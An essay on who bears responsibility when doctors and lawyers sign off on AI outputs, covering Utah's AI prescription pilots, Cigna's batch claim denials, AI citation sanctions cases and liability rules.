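Andreas Matthias described the basic difficulty in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally answer for what a machine does only if they control it, meaning they can predict and influence its behaviour. An engineer who designs a lift badly meets that condition, and so does an operator who ignores the manual. But a system that keeps learning after its release may behave in ways neither could foresee. Matthias concluded that nobody may then be responsible in the ordinary sense, and that society must either give up such machines or accept the responsibility gap.

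Many medical systems stop learning before hospitals buy them, so the argument applies to them less directly. A radiologist still can't predict what a fixed model will output for a particular scan, but other people controlled which model was chosen, whether it was tested locally, and how many scans she has to read in a day.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for keeping a person responsible, which apply generally although the paper is partly about autonomous weapons. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts of the situation and to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. For example, a program that stops renewing a drug when the patient reports fainting tracks a doctor's reasons for caution. The second, tracing, requires at least one person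 involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise her own responsibility for its effects. Tracing fails if the engineer knows the error rate but not how doctors use the system's answers, and the doctor who signs off on those answers has never been told the error rate.

On this account, a doctor could keep meaningful control of a program even if nobody approves each of its actions, provided that its behavior tracks the right reasons and she understands it well enough to answer for what it does.

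In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can be wrongly blamed for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, but Uber had assigned her to watch for hours over a machine that seldom needed help, which people do badly.

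In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them, as the experiments on automation bias also suggest. He also found that the promise of a human check makes a poor algorithm look safe enough to adopt and lets agencies and vendors shift accountability to front-line staff. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed human check.

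Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible, while Elish worried that the wrong person would be held responsible. Both can happen in the same case, because when nobody clearly controlled the outcome, people will tend to blame whoever signed.

### A test for the person who signs

These accounts suggest a practical test of whether a signer's responsibility is real:

- **Information.** Could she see what she needed to judge the case, and did she know how the system tends to fail?
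- **Competence.** Could she recognise a wrong answer?
- **Time.** Did her workload allow her to look for one?
- **Authority.** Could she change the answer without needing permission or suffering for it?
- **Record.** Do people in her position sometimes change the answer?

The requirements for information and competence come from the tracing condition, and those for time and authority come from the situations that Elish and Green describe. The professional needs all four. For example, an extra hour with a retinal photograph doesn't help a family doctor who can't read it. The fifth item, the record, is evidence about the other four, and it is the only one that an outsider can check without watching the professional work.

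A reviewer's log has to be long to show whether she is really checking the system's outputs. If 2% of the outputs are wrong and she catches 70% of the errors, she should correct about 14 errors in 1,000 outputs. If her log shows 1,000 approvals and no corrections, either the system is far more accurate than anyone thought or she isn't really reviewing it, and testing her with planted errors would show which. A log of 50 approvals proves little, because she would expect to correct fewer than one error in 50 outputs.

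### How the oversight chain thins

A chain of people and systems, called the oversight chain, usually connects an AI output to the professional who answers for it. Organisations tend to reduce the checks in this chain step by step as they come to trust the AI system. The table is based on 1,000 prescriptions, of which 20 are wrong, and a doctor who needs three minutes for each check and catches 70% of the errors she looks at. In the last row, the system holds back 50 doubtful prescriptions for her to check, including 5 of the wrong ones.

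| What the doctor checks | Errors stopped in time | Errors found afterwards | Errors nobody finds | Her time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every prescription, before it goes out | 14 | 0 | 6 | 50 hours |
| Every prescription, afterwards | 0 | 14 | 6 | 50 hours |
| A random 10%, afterwards | 0 | 1.4 | 18.6 | 5 hours |
| Only those the system holds back | 3.5 | 0 | 16.5 | 2.5 hours |

Checking every prescription after it is issued takes the doctor as long as checking it beforehand, but patients no longer have to wait for her. She saves a lot of time only when she checks a sample of one in ten and never sees the rest.

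Acting on alerts stops more errors than sampling in this example, but if she reviews only the alerts, she will miss the errors the system made with confidence, and the programme may look better than it is. A random sample lets her estimate the error rate for all 1,000. A clinic that stops checking everything should therefore check a random sample as well as the alerts.

Once the doctor reviews only a sample of prescriptions, she fails the test for most of them because she never opened them. She may still pass it for the decision whether to continue the programme, and that responsibility is real if she sees good data and has the power to stop the programme. But a patient who sees a doctor's name on her own prescription may reasonably think that the doctor considered her case.

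### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has set out this kind of reduced human responsibility in a public agreement. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, announced that its app could issue initial prescriptions for acne in the state. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), a Utah adult verifies her identity, gives informed consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. After 10 to 15 minutes, she gets a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Prices start at $4.99 a month.

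In Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, physicians' involvement shrinks in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives much the same account, but some reports differ. For example, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

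To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing everything.

Acne is a sensible place to try this. The AI can choose only from mild treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or escalate minors, people with severe acne, and anyone pregnant or breastfeeding. Most mistakes would probably mean irritated skin or a few wasted months. But a face scan can't detect pregnancy, so that exclusion presumably depends on what the patient tells the app. Two physicians reading the same answers would have no better way of knowing, although a dermatologist talking to her could follow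 up on a hesitant reply.

In the first stage, the physicians appear to have the competence and authority that the test requires, and whether they have the time depends on their workload. In the second, a physician can't stop a bad prescription, but she can correct it within about a week, which is probably soon enough for an acne cream. In the third, she will never see about nine in ten cases unless a problem brings them to her attention. The state still requires the company to send every prescription under the licence of a physician, who is the prescriber of record.

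Utah can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions under federal law, including whether the app is a medical device that needed the Food and Drug Administration's permission.

### What a clean record can prove

The stages depend on the idea that a good record justifies lighter checks, but how much a record can show depends on its length. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out an error rate if it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. For an error rate of 3%, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so a perfect first stage would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The highest compatible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of correct prescriptions, so after 500 it falls to about 0.6%.

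At an error rate of 3%, an app with 10,000 patients would give 300 of them a wrong prescription, and at 0.6% it would give 60 of them one. These rates are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower, but they assume that reviewers notice every error. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors and find none, the upper limit is about 4.2% after 100 cases and 0.85% after 500.

The company needs only 95% agreement between physicians and the AI. If physicians agreed with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since two dermatologists might choose different creams. The AI could also be wrong when both physicians agree with it, because its answer may influence them unless they choose a treatment before seeing it.

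A small pilot is even less informative about rare harms. If one patient in 2,000 had a severe reaction, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, the state would need about 3,000 patients with no cases.

Checking a sample later helps only if the sample is large. If the app issues 2,000 prescriptions a month and 20 are wrong, a 10% sample will contain two of the errors on average, but about one month in eight it will contain none.

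### The renewal pilot and its named prescriber

Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets an AI system renew existing prescriptions but not start new ones. Its original list had 192 drugs, including blood thinners, antidepressants and diabetes medicines, but no controlled substances. The stages of physician review are similar to Nolla's but longer. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, provides that physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

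A total of 250 patients across 192 drugs is little more than one patient per drug, so a clean record would have provided almost no evidence about most of the drugs. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines moves up only after 250 prescriptions in that group. It also removed flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. Both changes make the evidence more relevant to the individual patient.

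Physicians objected strongly to the pilot. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating safely. That is a good defence of the first phase, but the board was concerned that the AI would later authorise renewals without this review.

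After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When its system and clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

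Supporters can also point to how doctors renew prescriptions now. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) notes that a patient who emails for a renewal is asking an overloaded doctor for unpaid work, and argues that the pilot deserves careful analysis rather than dismissal. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient, whereas its own system has to ask about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. A doctor who clicks "approve" between appointments may also have only nominal responsibility, and the AI may well review the renewal more thoroughly.

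But that doctor at least has some connection with the patient. A critic in Drug Topics (2026) warned that a patient's usual prescriber would not learn of a Doctronic renewal without looking for it. The state's slides list better continuity of care among the later changes to the pilot. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes another risk, from drugs whose doses need frequent adjustment.

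In the Doctronic agreement, the state agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules, including rules on unprofessional conduct, against a provider who facilitates a prescription renewal "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. This waiver describes nominal responsibility almost exactly, since the doctor contributes only a name and a licence.

It would be harsh to discipline a doctor for a renewal that the state had allowed an AI to issue without her, which is a fair reason for the waiver. But the waiver is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's answers to the public, which describe an accountable practitioner behind every order and call the licensing standards for the responsible professionals "untouched". Patients can still sue, so the doctor's name may matter in court. But if she never saw the renewal, her name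 offers little assurance that anyone exercised medical judgment.

### What Utah's patients are told

Before Doctronic's AI discusses a renewal, the company must give the patient its name and contact details, tell her she is dealing with generative AI, explain exactly how it will use and share her data, and tell her how to complain to the state. She must acknowledge this before continuing. Under the company's proposal, patients will also consent to take part and can ask for a physician's review at any point.

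This is better than most notices hospital patients get. It covers data well, and the right to a human review makes refusal fairly easy. But the required list omits how often the AI errs, what the physician's check consists of, who answers for mistakes, and which phase the pilot is in. A patient in the first phase, when a doctor reads the renewal before it goes out, could therefore receive the same disclosure as a patient in the third, when a doctor will probably never see it.

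One extra sentence would fix that. In the first phase it could be "A doctor will check this renewal before your pharmacy receives it", and in the third, "A doctor checks about one renewal in ten afterwards and will probably not see yours." Some patients who read the second version would ask for a review, which is a good reason to include it.

Nolla's patients also give informed consent before the face scan, and they can message a physician at no extra cost. Responsibility is clearer in their case because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its user terms to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The company must submit those terms to the state for review before it starts.

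### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A doctor's signature can become a formality when nobody limits the workload, as the case of the insurer Cigna shows. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared the diagnosis with a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay for the test or procedure. Doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors did not open the patients' files.

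At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each. The doctors were competent and, on paper, had the authority to approve a claim, but they had almost no time and, without the files, lacked the information they needed. No one can decide in 1.2 seconds whether a patient needed a test, so the doctors' responsibility for the individual denials was nominal.

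Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the program sped up payment for common, low-cost tests, did not use AI, and was used only after patients had received care. Reviewing claims after care reduces the harm, but patients can still receive unexpected bills. Because the program was simple, the case shows that a signature can become nominal even without advanced AI.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, and a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue in March 2025. The patients argued that their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and that signing a program's denials in bulk was not such a decision. In February 2025, a judge in Minnesota had let similar contract claims proceed against UnitedHealth because the insurer's documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians.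 Neither ruling decided whether the patients' allegations were true.

These cases suggest that a promise of human judgment can have legal force. A patient may struggle to prove that a hospital should have mentioned its software, but may have a stronger claim if the hospital promised that a doctor would decide and no doctor really did.

California has since required a physician or another competent health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. The law, in effect since January 2025, sets no minimum time for the review, so it is open to Green's objection. An insurer could comply on paper by assigning a doctor who has the legal power to decide but no time to review the case. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, in *The AI Arms Race In Health Insurance Utilization Review* (2026), conclude that insurers and health care providers have not yet fully met the challenge of governing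 these tools responsibly.

### A lawyer with ten agents

AI agents could put lawyers in a similar position. Suppose a lawyer supervises ten agents that research points of law, draft letters, answer routine emails and update case files. If each agent takes 20 actions a day that need her approval, she has 200 to check. Even if she does nothing else in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each. That is enough time to check an appointment, but not a letter that gives up a legal argument.

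The supervising professional has the competence and authority to review the agent's work, but lacks the time and information. An agent's summary of what it did may omit the step that went wrong, such as calculating a deadline from the wrong date. The firm could use her approval log to help determine whether she checks the original documents for such errors. If she approves 4,000 actions a month and changes three, someone at the firm should find out why.

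A lawyer can keep real control by dividing the work according to its consequences. Agents could sort documents and schedule meetings while she checks only a sample. They would wait for her to read the underlying material before sending anything to the other side, filing anything with a court or advising a client. If that leaves 15 items a day at 15 minutes each, she needs three and three-quarter hours, which is heavy but possible. The bar's ban on delegating judgment to AI alone supports this approach, but a firm could comply with its wording while still giving her all 200 items.

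### Who answers in law

Agreeing to the use of AI does not mean agreeing to careless work. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), a patient had signed a release from liability for negligence to be admitted to a university hospital in Los Angeles. California's Supreme Court held that the hospital could not rely on the release, partly because someone who needs treatment has no real power to bargain. For the same reason, a signed form accepting the risks of AI would probably not protect a hospital that used the system carelessly. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a lawyer likewise can't limit her liability for future malpractice unless the client has a separate lawyer for that agreement.

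A doctor who follows an AI's wrong answer is liable if a reasonably careful doctor would not have followed it. But a doctor who had no way of noticing the error may not have been negligent, and her patient then needs a claim against someone else. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and may be negligent itself if it bought an untested system or gave reviewers an impossible workload.

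Courts have punished lawyers for filing invented citations. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the lawyers had not checked the cases and stood by the citations after the court questioned them.

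Using specialist legal products has not excused lawyers either. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer prepared an outline with several AI tools, including two made for legal research, and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used it in a brief. Nobody checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. The special master, a retired judge handling part of the case, ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 but did not sanction any individual lawyer.

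Two months later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a judge in Alabama did the opposite after a lawyer added false ChatGPT citations to a colleague's draft. The judge removed three lawyers from the case and publicly reprimanded them, but did not sanction their firm, which had a policy on AI and had acted reasonably. The lawyers in both cases had the information, competence and authority to check the citations, and could have done so in a few hours. Neither case therefore fits Elish's description well, although in *Lacey* each person in the chain seems to have assumed that someone else had checked.

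Vendors are harder to hold liable. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, which matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. For drugs and many devices, a maker can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor instead. If courts apply that rule to AI, a vendor could put "clinicians must verify all outputs" in its manual and argue that any harm was the doctor's fault. The warning would protect the vendor even if nobody could verify all the outputs in the time available.

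Contracts often shift the cost of software errors from the vendor to the professional or institution using the system. Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year for a system and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If a patient wins $2 million from the hospital over an error in the software, the hospital can recover at most $100,000 from the vendor and must pay the other $1.9 million itself. Some contracts also require the hospital to cover claims against the vendor. The contract doesn't bind the patient, but it reduces what the vendor loses when its product fails, which weakens the vendor's incentive to prevent failures. Large hospital systems can negotiate better terms, while a small practice or a solo lawyer usually has to accept what the vendor offers.

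The European Union is moving more of this cost to manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can't use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person. The patient still has to show that the product was defective, but a court may presume a defect in some cases where the technical evidence is excessively difficult to produce.

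### Should the signer be liable without fault?

A simpler solution would be strict liability, under which whoever signs pays for every error, careless or not. Injured patients would not have to work out which of several companies was at fault, and professionals would have a strong reason to check AI output or refuse to sign it. They could buy insurance, and people could tell from the premiums which systems were dangerous. Strict liability need not imply blame, since it only decides who bears a loss. On this view, whether the signer had real control matters little, because she accepted the risk when she took the fee.

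The weakness of this argument is that the signer often doesn't control how much she can check. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, suppose each error costs $10,000. Fifty hours of checking at $200 an hour costs $10,000 and prevents 14 errors, saving $140,000. A signer who is strictly liable and controls her own time will do it. But if her hospital allows her only five hours, she can check 100 outputs and prevent between one and two errors. She would still owe about $186,000 for the rest, however carefully she worked.

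If the hospital had to pay instead, it would have a strong reason to give her the other 45 hours. The rule therefore produces careful review only when it applies to the organisation that sets the workload, because an employee who doesn't set it can be punished but can't give herself more time. Supporters point out that the signer could refuse to sign, but a junior radiologist who refused would probably lose her job to someone who didn't. Making her liable would also let the hospital carry on as before while she absorbed the blame, which is what Elish warns about.

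The objection is much weaker for people who can choose. A lawyer in sole practice chooses her own workload and tools. A doctor who accepts a fee to be the named prescriber for thousands of renewals can decline it, and no hospital depends on her to keep running. It seems fair to hold both responsible for errors they agreed to sign for.

The better arrangement is probably to separate compensation from blame. The organisation that chose the system and set the staffing would compensate patients whether or not anyone was careless, and would recover part of the cost from the vendor if the product was defective. Licensing boards and courts would discipline an individual only if she passed the first four parts of the test, meaning she could have caught the error but did not. A lawyer who cites a fake case without looking it up would still face sanctions. If a doctor had only 1.2 seconds for a decision,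 the managers who gave her so little time would have to explain why, and she would not be the main person to answer for it.

Utah's agreements already contain parts of this arrangement. Companies must insure themselves against harm from AI or show that they can pay for it, and the Doctronic waiver protects the named prescriber from some discipline. But an injured patient may still have to prove negligence, and it is unclear what counts as negligence when a program follows an approved protocol and gets the answer wrong. The state could settle that by making the company liable for any harm from a wrong prescription that no physician had reviewed. The company would then have to weigh the savings from each reduction in review against the cost of the errors that got through.
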